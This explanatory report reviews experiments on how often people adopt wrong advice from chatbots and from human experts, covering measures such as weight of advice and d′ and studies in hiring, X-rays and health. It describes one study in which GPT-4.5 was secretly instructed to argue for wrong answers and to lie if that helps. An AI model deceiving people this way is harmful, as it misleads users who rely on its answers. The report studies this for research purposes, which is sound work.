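# How often people adopt deliberately wrong advice from chatbots and from human experts

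## The question and how it is measured

Advice-taking research, a branch of psychology and management research, studies how people revise a judgment after hearing someone else's. For most of the field's history, the adviser was another person or a simple statistical formula. Since chatbots came into wide use at the end of 2022, the adviser has often been a large language model, a system trained on text that answers questions in ordinary prose. These systems are often right but sometimes wrong, and their wrong answers sound as fluent and confident as their right ones. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of lawyers who unknowingly filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had made up.

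It is hard to learn from everyday use how often people catch wrong advice, because nobody records the errors that go unnoticed. Experimenters therefore give participants a deliberately wrong answer, called a planted error, and record whether they adopt it.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions like this one. A person sitting in a canoe in a swimming pool takes a rock out of the canoe and puts it into the pool. Does the water level go up or down? It goes down. The rock displaces its own weight in water while it is in the canoe, but only its own volume once it is on the bottom, which is less water because rock is denser. In a preliminary test with 90 students, only 19% got this right.

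Suppose a participant answers "down" and rates her confidence at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. She then exchanges text messages for up to five minutes with "an advisor". The advisor is in fact OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with hidden instructions to argue for "up", to lie if that helps, and never to change its position. Afterwards she answers again. If she now says "up", she has adopted the planted error, which this report calls uptake. The "following rate" is the share of trials in which a participant's final answer matches the advice.

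### Appreciation, aversion and overreliance

People sometimes give more weight to advice from machines than to advice from other people. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 participants to guess a person's weight from a photograph, showed them the advice "163 pounds", and let them guess again. Some participants read that an algorithm had calculated the figure from earlier participants' estimates, while others read that it was the average of those estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm simply took the average. Participants moved 45% of the way towards the figure when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% of the way when they thought it came from people. People also gave more weight to the algorithm's advice when forecasting a song's place in the charts and when guessing whether two strangers would find each other attractive.

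Algorithm appreciation means giving the same advice more weight because it comes from a machine, and algorithm aversion means giving it less. Researchers in the field expected aversion, and 119 of them predicted on average that participants in the attraction experiment would lean towards the human advice. Logg and colleagues point out that the work researchers usually cite for aversion, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, is only about what people do after they have seen an algorithm make a mistake.

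The person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds. The advice was off by only one pound, so participants who followed it more closely also guessed better, and the experiment cannot show whether they would have moved just as far towards 220. Studies that use good advice generally have this problem, because a participant who examines each recommendation can be distinguished from one who accepts them all only when the adviser is wrong. Aversion is ambiguous in the same way, since refusing to listen to machines reduces accuracy when the machine is right and prevents an error only by luck when it is wrong.

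Ibrahim and colleagues use "overreliance" to mean accepting a wrong output or handing over a decision that one should have kept. It is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude, and a person in a hurry may follow a system she does not much trust. A slightly stricter definition is useful for experiments with planted errors, in which a participant overrelies if she follows wrong advice when her own judgment, or a check she could have made, would have done better. Someone who knows nothing about a subject and cannot check the advice does well to always follow an adviser who is right nine times out of ten, so she is not overrelying when she adopts the occasional error. Underreliance is rejecting advice that was right.

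Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure whether people rely on AI advice when they should and only then. Their main criticism of the wider literature is that many researchers use agreement with the system, or trust in it, as a proxy for appropriate reliance. A user who accepts everything from an accurate system will score well on agreement without showing any ability to tell its good advice from its bad.

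### Two sources, right and wrong

An experiment could settle whether appreciation persists when advice is bad by varying both the source of the advice and whether it is right. Participants would answer a question and then be randomly assigned to receive right or wrong advice from either a language model or an expert. The questions and the wrong answers would be the same for both sources. The experiment would produce four rates, showing how often participants follow right and wrong advice from each source.

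Few experiments come close to this. Logg and colleagues varied the source of the advice but kept the advice good. In three of their four experiments, Jones and colleagues varied whether the advice was correct but had no human adviser. *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023) came closer. In that study, 118 students at Berkeley answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions from 25 academic subjects and received advice written by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Some students saw the advice attributed to an "AI chatbot" and others to an "expert", and some of the advice was wrong. The label made no significant difference to how much weight students gave the advice, and correctness made at most a small difference, about 3 percentage points. But no human expert wrote the advice, and the errors were GPT-3.5's own mistakes, not deliberate ones.

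Even when all four rates are known, "appreciation extends to bad advice" could mean three different things. It could mean that people often follow wrong advice from a language model, which one rate is enough to show. It could mean that people follow wrong advice more often when it comes from a model than when it comes from an expert, which takes two rates. This is the literal sense, because appreciation is a comparison. Or it could mean that people are worse at telling right advice from wrong when it comes from a model than when it comes from an expert, which takes all four.

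Frequent adoption of a chatbot's wrong advice is easily confused with algorithm appreciation, the tendency to follow advice more when it comes from an algorithm than from a person. If participants adopted 60% of a chatbot's errors and 60% of a doctor's, there would be good reason to worry about chatbots but no algorithm appreciation.

### Following rates and the chance baseline

Counting how often people agree with an adviser overstates the adviser's influence, since they would often have given the same answer alone. *Knowing About Knowing*, a 2023 study of reliance on AI systems, therefore distinguishes two fractions. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the advice. The switch fraction, which measures influence, is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the adviser's answer. If a participant initially agrees with the adviser on seven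 of ten questions and switches to the adviser's answer on one of the other three, her agreement fraction is 0.8 and her switch fraction is one third.

Some people would switch without any persuasion, particularly on a question with two possible answers and no strong view about either. Jones and colleagues allow for this with a chance baseline:

chance of switching = (1 − confidence) / 2

Confidence runs from 0 to 1. The baseline is 0.5 for a participant with no idea, 0.2 for the canoe participant, whose confidence is 0.6, and 0 for a participant who is certain. In the first experiment, the decisive question was one that each participant felt unsure about, and the baseline averaged 40%. In the third, it was the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the baseline was about 2.8%. A following rate of 40% would therefore be no better than chance in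 the first experiment but about 14 times chance in the third, which is a reason not to compare raw following rates across studies. The baseline also assumes that people's stated confidence is accurate. Having a control group answer twice without advice would measure spontaneous switching directly.

### Weight of advice

Where the answer is a number, people can go part of the way. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

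weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Someone who first estimates 40, receives advice of 80 and settles on 60 has moved 20 out of a possible 40, which is a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they fully adopted it. Logg and colleagues report that people typically move 30 to 35% of the way towards another person's advice, although they would do better on average to move halfway towards the estimate of a randomly chosen adviser.

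The formula does not include the true answer. In the example, the weight is 0.5 whether the truth is 80, in which case the participant halved her error, or 40, in which case her first estimate was exactly right and she moved 20 points away from it. The weight therefore helps answer the present question only if the researchers report it separately for right and wrong advice.

Zhang adapts the measure to multiple-choice questions by asking for probabilities. A student who gives the advised answer a 25% chance before the advice and 55% after it has moved 30 of the 75 percentage points to certainty, which gives a weight of 0.4. This version detects shifts of opinion that don't change the final choice.

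An average weight of 0.4 also need not mean that anyone moved 40% of the way toward the advice, because it can combine responses that barely moved with others that moved much further. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022), participants answered on a sliding scale before and after receiving advice, in tasks such as dating a painting or spotting sarcasm. Depending on the task, they moved the slider noticeably in between 34% and 54.5% of responses and left it roughly where it was in the rest. The source label affected how often they moved it, but once they had decided to move, they used advice from humans and from AI in much the same way.

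### Discrimination and the general tendency to follow

A following rate for wrong advice mixes up two things: how well a person can tell that the advice is wrong, and how inclined she is to follow advice at all. Signal detection theory separates them. The theory is about observers who have to decide whether a faint signal is present, such as a blip on a radar screen, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for how people detect inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, turned it into a calculation. Let H be the following rate for right advice and F the following rate for wrong advice, both counted only where the person and the adviser disagreed at first. Then

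d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The first quantity, pronounced "d-prime", measures discrimination. It is zero for someone who follows right and wrong advice equally often and grows as the difference between the two rates increases. The criterion measures general reluctance to accept advice. It is negative for someone who tends to accept advice whatever its quality and positive for someone who tends to reject it.

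An invented example shows why both rates are necessary. Participants follow adviser A 90% of the time when A is right and 60% of the time when A is wrong. They follow adviser B 70% of the time when B is right and 30% of the time when B is wrong.

| | Followed when right (H) | Followed when wrong (F) | d′ | Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser A | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Adviser B | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 |

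Participants tell good advice from bad almost equally well with either adviser, yet they adopt A's errors twice as often as B's. The difference is entirely in their criterion, meaning that they are readier to follow A whether its advice is good or bad. If A is a language model and B an expert, people often follow the model's wrong advice, and do so more often than they follow the expert's, but they are no worse at telling right advice from wrong when it comes from the model.

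Which adviser leaves people better off depends on how often the advice is wrong. If the adviser is right in 50 of 100 disagreements over questions with two possible answers, participants end up with 65 correct answers under A (45 from following good advice and 20 from resisting bad advice) and 70 under B. If the adviser is right in 90, the totals are 85 under A and still 70 under B.

Actual figures can differ considerably from the invented ones. Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments, on matters from skin cancer to faked videos. The AI was mostly a specialised classifier, not a chatbot. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. These averages give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a criterion of roughly 0.6. So these people were poor at telling right advice from wrong, and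 they avoided adopting more errors mainly because they were reluctant to change their minds about anything.

A low d′ does not by itself show that the person was careless, because the advice may have contained no visible signs of error. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a 2026 framework for human oversight, lists what can keep people from noticing such signs: poorly designed interfaces, too little time, and lapses of attention, motivation or training. The canoe participant, who sees only the answer "up", has no reasoning to inspect. If she is also given an argument, she can look for flaws in it, but it may also persuade her that a wrong answer is right.

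### Who stands in for the expert

The word "expert" means different things in different studies. In some, it is only a label on text that somebody or something else produced. For example, GPT-3.5 wrote all the advice from Zhang's "expert". This design keeps the advice identical in both conditions, so any difference in uptake must come from what participants believe about the source. But the human label often does not refer to an expert. Logg and colleagues attributed the advice on body weight to earlier participants. Vodrahalli and colleagues attributed theirs to a group of peers, and built it from the answers of about 50 earlier participants. A preference for an algorithm over peers does not imply a preference for it over experts.

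Other studies use a live lay person as the human adviser, with an answer to defend. In the fourth experiment of Jones and colleagues, participants recruited online talked in pairs, and one member of each pair was told to argue for an assigned answer. Answers were assigned regardless of what the advisers believed, and the human advisers argued against their own first answer on 48% of trials. They had no special knowledge of physics or probability. If they do worse than a language model, the reason may be that they know less or have less practice at arguing, and the result does not show how participants would respond to a physicist.

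Working professionals appear mostly in experiments that compare finished texts, such as a lawyer's and a chatbot's advice on the same problem. The expertise is real, but the texts differ in length, tone and content as well as in origin, and a reader who prefers the chatbot's advice may be responding to any of these. Experiments with labels measure how beliefs about the source affect people, while experiments with real texts measure the effect of the texts. Live conversations also capture the effect of how the adviser responds to disagreement. Because these designs measure different things, their results can differ without contradicting each other.

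The people who receive the advice are seldom specialists either. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

### Planted errors and honest mistakes

Planting errors lets the experimenter separate the correctness of the advice from the difficulty of the question. The same canoe question can come with an argument for "down" in one conversation and for "up" in the next. Naturally occurring errors do not allow this separation because they cluster on particular questions.

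An AI's own mistakes also tend to occur on questions that people find hard. Berger and colleagues looked at cases where a person and an AI disagreed, and compared their answers with that of a second person who had seen neither. The second person's answer matched the AI's 71% of the time when the AI was right, and still matched it 53% of the time when the AI was wrong. People would therefore often have made the AI's mistakes unaided, which makes those mistakes hard to catch. An experimenter, by contrast, can plant an error on any question, including one that no competent adviser would get wrong.

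The planted errors in Jones and colleagues' experiments varied widely in how plausible they were. "Up" is a natural error for the canoe question because most people already believe it. Another question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half of its day-ten size. The answer is day nine, and when the model had to argue for day five, it conceded in 54% of conversations. It never conceded on 11 of the 30 questions. The average rate at which people follow planted errors therefore depends a good deal on which errors the experimenters chose.

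Advisers also behave differently when the error is planted. An adviser who is honestly mistaken may hedge, or back down when someone raises a good objection, whereas one with a planted error has instructions to keep defending it. Planted errors could be more persuasive than honest ones because of this persistence, or less so because it is awkward to argue for something one knows to be false. Jones and colleagues list this among their limitations and suspect that planted errors are less persuasive, since people and AI systems may both persuade better when they choose their own position or are wrong by accident. The issue hardly arises when the advice is only a number. Vodrahalli and colleagues shifted a quarter of their advice away from the correct end of the scale, by a fifth of the scale's width, and gave no argument for it.

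The proportion of planted errors can also affect how often people follow wrong advice. Half or all of the advice in an experiment may be wrong, while a good chatbot is wrong far less often on ordinary factual questions. In the signal detection model, this difference can matter even for a perfectly rational participant. Suppose that her d′ is 1 and that following bad advice and rejecting good advice are equally bad. If the adviser is right in half of their disagreements, her best criterion is 0, and she will follow 69% of the right advice and 31% of the wrong. If the adviser is right in nine disagreements out of ten, her best criterion is about −2.2, and she will follow over 99% of the right advice and about 95% of the wrong. Her ability to spot an error is the same in both cases, but she needs stronger evidence to justify overruling an adviser who is usually right.

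Real participants can adjust in this way only if they find out how often the adviser is wrong. Jones and colleagues gave each participant four conversations in which the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong, and then a fifth in which it disagreed with them. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the adviser persuaded them in the fifth 95%, 80% and 61% of the time. When they weren't told the answers, the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%. Zhang, whose students also saw the correct answers during the experiment, estimates that each rise of 10 percentage points in an adviser's apparent accuracy added about 6 points to the weight of advice when the adviser was labelled a chatbot and about 5 when it was labelled an expert. An experiment that plants many errors and reveals them will therefore tend to reduce how often participants adopt later ones.

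Instructions can also make people wary. Participants in the study by Jones and colleagues read in the consent form that it involved some deception, and in the instructions that the adviser "may not always be correct". Vodrahalli and colleagues told their participants that the source was 80% accurate. Few people get such a specific warning when they ask a chatbot something at home. But people at home may have more reason to care about the answer than the students who considered the canoe, who received course credit whether they were right or wrong.

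## The same wrong advice labelled as coming from an AI or from a human

Experiments that keep the advice the same and change only the source label show how much people's beliefs about the adviser affect whether they follow it. For example, two groups of recruiters may read the same mistaken recommendation of an unqualified applicant, with one group told that it came from recruiting software and the other that it came from a colleague.

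In this design, participants rely on a few words of description to know who or what gave the advice. They might take "AI" to mean a diagnostic program or a sports model, and only two of the experiments below described it as a chatbot. The human might be a radiologist, a new colleague or a stranger on the internet.

### Physicians, word puzzles and exam questions

Gaube and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave physicians chest X-rays together with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts had written all of the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI system. The physicians' diagnoses were significantly less accurate when the advice was inaccurate, whichever label it had. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it seemed to come from an AI, but physicians with less expertise in the task did not.

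So people can think less of a source and still follow its errors just as often, which matters because several later experiments collected only ratings. Ratings can also change between studies. In a follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube and colleagues (2023) labelled the advice as coming from an AI or a human radiologist, and this time physicians rated the AI's advice higher. All of the advice was correct, so the study cannot show whether physicians would also have followed an AI's errors more often.

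The clearest early case of people changing their answers more often for an algorithm than for other people involved word puzzles. In *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*, Bogert, Lauharatanahirun and Schecter (2022) had 154 people answer 18 puzzles each, receive advice, and answer again. Half of the advice was low quality. One group read that the advice came from an algorithm trained on similar problems, and the other read that it was the consensus guess of other people. Participants changed their answers 31% of the time under the algorithm label and 18% under the crowd label, and the difference held for good and bad advice separately. The algorithm group also finished with fewer correct answers, 66.5% against 79.7%.

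Most of that last difference was probably there before anyone received advice, so it is weak evidence that the algorithm label does harm. The published counts imply that about 59% of first answers were correct in the algorithm group and about 73% in the crowd group. After advice, accuracy rose by roughly 8 points in one group and 7 in the other. People who start out wrong also have more reason to change their minds, which would explain part of the gap between 31% and 18%. It doesn't seem to explain all of it, because the odds of changing were still 1.9 times higher under the algorithm label in a regression that controlled for the first answer.

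A better measure of harm is how often people gave up a correct answer. By the same counts, this happened about 6% of the time in the algorithm group and 3% in the crowd group. So there was probably some algorithm appreciation, and it did a little harm, though the comparison was only with a crowd of peers.

Zhang did use the word "expert", but didn't say what the person was an expert in. Among the Berkeley students who saw an answer with no justification, those who thought it came from an expert gave it 2.7 percentage points less weight than those who thought it came from an AI chatbot. The margin of error was about 12 points either way, so the result just rules out a gap as large as the 15 points that Logg and colleagues found for estimates of body weight, but not a gap of 10. Zhang calculates that confirming a difference of the size observed would have taken about four times as many students.

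Zhang's main regressions also have no term for whether the label mattered more when the advice was wrong. They do show that the students generally undervalued the advice, giving it an average weight of 0.37 when 0.61 would have earned them the best scores. Even when students ended up giving the advised answer a 10% or lower chance of being correct, it was correct 42% of the time. This underestimation appeared under both labels.

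### Following rates in a hiring task

Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, report two experiments that show how often participants followed right and wrong advice under each label. Participants played a recruiter looking for a head of quality management at an automotive company. They had up to 45 seconds for each of 16 two-page résumés, half of which met the selection criteria, and then marked the applicant as suitable or unsuitable.

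Some participants read that "your colleague, Julia Schmid", who had recently joined the company as a recruiter, had screened the résumés beforehand. Others read that AI-Hire, an "AI-based recruiting software" the company had recently introduced, had screened them. A control group received no advice. Three quarters of the advice was correct, and the résumés that came with deliberately wrong advice were chosen at random.

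The first experiment had 370 students. Their decisions were correct 68.2% of the time without advice, 72.7% with correct advice and 57.6% with incorrect advice. Since there were only two possible answers, every wrong decision after incorrect advice matched that advice, so the students followed it 42.4% of the time. The control group misjudged 31.8% of the résumés without advice, so the advice itself added only about 11 percentage points. Cecil and colleagues repeated the experiment with 242 people who worked in human resources and had three years of experience on average. Their accuracy was 68.2% without advice and 71.4% with correct advice, but it still fell to 55.9% with incorrect advice.

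Students made slightly better decisions when the advice was labelled as coming from Julia Schmid rather than the AI. Cecil and colleagues describe this as a tendency towards algorithm aversion because students benefited less from the AI's advice. Their regression coefficients can be converted into how often students followed correct and incorrect advice under each label, and these rates suggest a different reading. The rates below are for a typical participant and résumé, so they differ a little from the raw averages.

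| Participants | Source label | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | AI-Hire | 74% | 45% |
| Students | Julia Schmid | 76% | 38% |
| HR employees | AI-Hire | 75% | 45% |
| HR employees | Julia Schmid | 72% | 42% |

The students did worse when advice was labelled as coming from the AI, almost entirely because they followed more of the wrong advice. They followed right advice about equally often under either label, but they adopted 45% of the errors attributed to AI-Hire and 38% of those attributed to their colleague. This pattern is closer to algorithm appreciation than to algorithm aversion.

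The finding is fragile, though. It was significant at first (p = .031) but not after Cecil and colleagues controlled for factors such as attitudes to AI and professional experience. Among the HR employees the gap was only 3 points and could easily be due to chance. There is also no good evidence that either label made people worse at telling right advice from wrong, because the interaction between label and correctness was not significant in either experiment (p = .195 for students and .164 for HR employees). Also, a recruiter who has just joined the company would hardly have an expert's authority.

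After finding that the label had little effect, Cecil and colleagues dropped the human adviser and tested whether explanations would help people catch the software's errors. In two experiments, the software highlighted the words in each résumé that had supposedly influenced its advice. In a third, it showed a bar for each selection criterion, green if the applicant met it fully and red if not. Wrong advice still reduced accuracy to between 61% and 63%, compared with 71% to 73% for people without advice. The explanations did not significantly change this, even when participants had unlimited time. The bars also made people who received wrong advice more confident in their decisions than people who received none.

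### Fractures, security alerts and Olympic matches

Three recent experiments used a human label that implied more expertise. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, showed X-rays of hands, arms, legs and feet to people recruited online. A line of advice such as "AI: Fractured" appeared above each image, and participants pressed a key to agree or disagree. The human advice was labelled "Other participants" in the first experiment and "Radiologists" in the second, where the instructions described the radiologists as trained. Each experiment had 46 participants, who saw every image twice, once under each label. The advice was right on roughly 65% of trials in the first experiment and 60% in the second.

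Participants rejected most of the wrong advice. They agreed with 82% of the right advice and 26% of the wrong advice in the first experiment, and with 84% and 22% in the second. One reason is that the researchers chose the fractures that were easiest to see. The label made no difference to agreement in the first experiment. In the second, it affected agreement when the advice correctly stated that a bone was not fractured. Participants accepted this advice 92% of the time when it was labelled as coming from radiologists and 88% of the time when it was labelled as coming from an AI. Van Maanen and colleagues report no matching increase in how often participants rejected wrong advice labelled as coming from an AI.

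The label had a more consistent effect on speed. Participants took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to the AI's advice in the first experiment and 47 milliseconds longer in the second. The researchers fitted a model in which evidence for agreeing and evidence for disagreeing both build up, and whichever reaches its threshold first determines the response. The estimates suggest that participants set a slightly higher threshold for the AI's advice, while evidence built up at the same rate under both labels. Van Maanen and colleagues conclude that people were slower because they were more cautious with the AI, rather than because they saw its advice as less reliable. This caution was slight compared with participants' general inclination to agree with whatever advice they saw, which was between 5 and 30 times larger.

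*Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (Van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference. The researchers trained 57 master's students in computer science to judge how likely attackers are to exploit a software flaw. The next day the students read eight reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, each with a recommendation to rate the likelihood as medium or high. The researchers had switched half of the recommendations from the centre's own rating to the other one. The supposed source was either A. Milliband, a senior risk analyst with over 15 years of experience, or HackHunter, "an established ML algorithm with high accuracy scores".

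The odds that a student disagreed were 1.9 times higher when the recommendation came from HackHunter. They were only 1.4 times higher when the recommended rating was wrong, and that difference was not statistically significant (p = .071). Taken at face value, these estimates suggest that the name on the recommendation mattered more to the students than whether it was right. Students with security experience disagreed less often overall, but there was no sign that they were better at spotting the wrong recommendations.

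This result should be treated with caution. Each wrong recommendation was only one step from the right one on a scale of low, medium and high, so the errors were subtle. Each student made eight judgments, but the regression that van Gerwen and colleagues describe has no term for the individual student, which can make a difference look more certain than it is. The plan for assigning recommendations has a more serious problem. In the version published for the first of the two student groups, every recommendation from Milliband is "medium" and every one from HackHunter is "high". Students in that group who were merely reluctant to call a threat high would have appeared to distrust the AI.

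*Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* (Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues, 2026) had more participants and a balanced set of errors. The researchers asked 273 people to estimate a given team's chance of winning for 70 men's football, handball and field hockey matches at the 2024 Olympic Games. They recruited largely among people active in these sports, and median self-rated expertise was 7 out of 10. Before the Games, they derived a realistic probability for each match from betting odds on the tournament winner, then shifted it up or down to create high and low versions about 15 percentage points apart. For each match, participants saw one of these versions labelled as the assessment of an "AI" or of an "expert", or saw no figure.

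Wunderlich and colleagues measured anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Estimates were 4.75 points higher after the high forecast than after the low one, about a third of the gap between the two forecasts. This effect was roughly 5.4 points under the AI label and 4.1 under the expert label, but the 1.32-point difference was not statistically significant (p = .156).

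The AI label made participants slightly more confident in their own estimates, by 0.1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001). The researchers had distorted all of the forecasts, so participants were more confident in estimates that relied on inaccurate figures.

Participants' stated opinions of the advice did not match how they used it. When Wunderlich and colleagues asked which information had been most helpful, 29% chose the expert, 17% the AI and 51% neither. Yet even the people who answered "neither" had moved by 2.7 points. Saying that the expert was more helpful evidently did not mean being influenced more by the expert, much as the radiologists' low opinion of AI advice did not clearly protect them from its errors.

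Wrong advice is also harder to recognise here than in the hiring task, where an applicant either meets the criteria or doesn't. A reader couldn't tell from a forecast of 52% instead of 45% that it was wrong. And because the experiment included no undistorted forecasts, it cannot show whether either label affects how well people tell good advice from bad.

### Flawed arguments and surprising health advice

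Labels can have much larger effects when people only rate what someone else has written than when they have to produce their own answer, as in the experiments so far. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as the argument that people should stick to the tradition of fearing snakes because it has long saved lives in Nepal. Everyone read the same text, but each participant saw all of the comments under one of five conditions: written by a human, by an AI, by a human with AI assistance, by an AI with human assistance, or with no information about the author.

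On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the logic of fallacious comments 3.35 on average when the comments were labelled as human-written and 2.53 when they were labelled as AI-written. They rated sound comments similarly under every label, at 3.84 on average. People therefore distinguished sound comments from fallacious ones much better under the AI label (a gap of about 1.3 points) than under the human label (about 0.5).

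Fallacious comments without a label received an average rating of 2.40, close to the figure for the AI label. So the human label made readers more lenient, while the AI label does not seem to have made them unusually critical. The label "human with AI assistance" also made readers more lenient, with an average rating of 3.37. Participants who saw either of these two lenient-rated labels finished about three minutes sooner, which Nahar and colleagues take as a sign that they relied more on the label and less on the argument.

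This is the opposite of what happened with Bogert's puzzles and, less certainly, with Cecil's students, where people were more easily led by the machine. The difference in tasks could matter, because people stuck on a puzzle need an answer and may think an algorithm is likely to have one, while people rating a comment need nothing from its author and may be more charitable to a fellow human. "Human" here also meant an ordinary commenter, so the leniency was not deference to expertise. The logic ratings also don't measure whether readers adopted the advice, since a reader can find an argument fairly logical without accepting its conclusion.

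In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026), 1,502 American adults read conversations in which a fictional patient received advice from a licensed nurse in an online portal, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the credibility of the nurse's advice at 3.53, the AI nurse's at 3.13 and ChatGPT's at 3.21. They were also somewhat more inclined to say that the patient should take the nurse's advice. The AI nurse had no advantage over ChatGPT, despite being described as a specialised medical system.

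Some participants saw advice that fits common expectations, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Others saw counterintuitive advice, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. People found the counterintuitive advice less credible (3.12 compared with 3.46), and this difference did not depend significantly on the source.

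The counterintuitive advice was accurate, so this was not a test of wrong advice. Participants who marked it down were rejecting something true because it sounded odd. If people judge nurses and chatbots alike by whether the advice sounds right, they are most likely to accept planted errors that agree with common sense, like the claim that the water in the pool goes up. Landrum and colleagues did not test whether such errors are equally convincing from both sources.

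Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, ran an experiment on AI labels with 433 participants (Yiqing Zhang, not the Zhang of the Berkeley study). According to The Debrief's report, *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible*, participants rated eight short science posts in the style of the Chinese platform Weibo. GPT-4 had generated all of them, some accurate and others modelled on common rumours. Some posts carried the label "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI", and the rest had no label. Participants found accurate posts less credible and false posts more credible when they were labelled.

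Lin and Zhang suggest that people see machines as objective and so take the AI label as a sign of factual reliability. But general faith in machines alone should have raised the credibility of the accurate posts too. The label brought the ratings of true and false posts closer together, and so made readers worse at telling them apart. No post had a human label, so the result does not show that people believe false claims more from an AI than from a human. Nahar and colleagues also had a condition without labels, and compared with that condition, the AI label left ratings of fallacious comments almost unchanged.

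### What the null results can rule out

In the experiments that measured what people did with the advice, the effect of the label varied. Bogert's puzzle solvers and Cecil's students moved further toward advice labelled as coming from an AI. The security students disagreed more with advice labelled that way, and people looking at X-rays accepted slightly less of the good advice when it had the AI label. In the other experiments, the researchers found no significant difference. This could mean that people adopt errors equally often from both sources, or that the experiments were too small to detect a difference.

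The Olympics study shows how wide the range of possible differences between the labels can be. Simulations showed that a difference had to be at least one fifth of the residual standard deviation for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The residual standard deviation measures how much individual estimates vary after everything in the model is taken into account. Given the variation later observed, one fifth of it is about 3.2 percentage points, or two thirds of the whole anchoring effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from half a point in favour of the expert to 3.1 points in favour of the AI. At the upper end, the AI's forecasts would have been twice as influential as the expert's.

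The hiring experiments were also too small to reliably detect a modest difference between the labels. Cecil and colleagues made three quarters of the advice correct, which kept the adviser believable but left only four planted errors per participant. That gave about 480 decisions on wrong advice for each label in the student experiment and about 320 in the experiment with HR employees. An experiment needs roughly 770 independent decisions for each label to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between following rates of 45% and 38%, and more if decisions by the same person resemble each other. The HR employees' results are compatible with anything from following 5 percentage points more of the colleague's errors than of the software's to following 11 points fewer.

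An equivalence test can show that two rates are practically equal. Researchers first decide how large a difference would matter, then check whether the data exclude a difference that large. Van Gerwen and colleagues tested equivalence for how biased the students thought the recommendations were, but not for how often they accepted them. Perceived bias was equivalent for Milliband and HackHunter, although students in the same experiment disagreed more often with HackHunter.

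Most of the null results are unlikely to be due to people not reading the label, because the researchers took precautions. Zhang's students had to identify their adviser correctly before they could start, and they could go back to the instructions to find out. Cecil and colleagues excluded people who failed a check. In van Gerwen's experiment only one student got the source wrong, on one report out of eight. More people missed the label in Nahar's experiment, which did not require them to get it right. There, 415 of the 505 participants identified their label correctly, and the effect on ratings of fallacious comments remained when the analysis included only them.

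Participants can notice a source label without believing it. Van Maanen and colleagues printed the source above every X-ray, where it was hard to overlook, but they did not ask whether participants believed that radiologists had given the advice. They cite similar studies in which up to 95% of participants believed the cover story. Making sure participants notice the label also makes these experiments less like everyday life. Landrum and colleagues excluded everyone who could not say where the advice came from, whereas people reading health advice online may never check who or what wrote it.

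## Real written answers from chatbots, doctors and other specialists

Several research teams have shown people real answers written by language models and by professionals, so the wording differs along with the source. Hiding who wrote each answer removes most of the effect of readers' beliefs about the source, if they can't guess who wrote it.

### Accurate and inaccurate medical answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected questions that doctors had answered on an online healthcare platform and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, answer them too. Physicians judged the accuracy of GPT-3's answers, and the researchers used 30 that were highly accurate, 30 of low accuracy and 30 of the doctors' answers. GPT-3 made its mistakes unprompted, but they count here as planted errors because the researchers knowingly showed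 them to participants.

Three experiments with 300 lay people followed. Participants could not reliably tell GPT-3's answers from the doctors'. When they didn't know the source, they rated GPT-3's accurate answers as significantly more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers. On average they also rated its inaccurate answers slightly above the doctors' on every measure, but the differences were not significant.

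Participants also said they were quite willing to follow the inaccurate advice, some of it potentially harmful, and to seek unnecessary medical attention. They were about as willing to act on these answers as on the doctors', or more willing.

In the third experiment, the researchers told participants who had supposedly given each answer. Participants trusted GPT-3's accurate answers more when they believed a doctor had given them, much as Landrum's participants found advice more credible when it came from a nurse. Physicians who evaluated the answers showed a similar bias, rating GPT-3's higher when they did not know the source.

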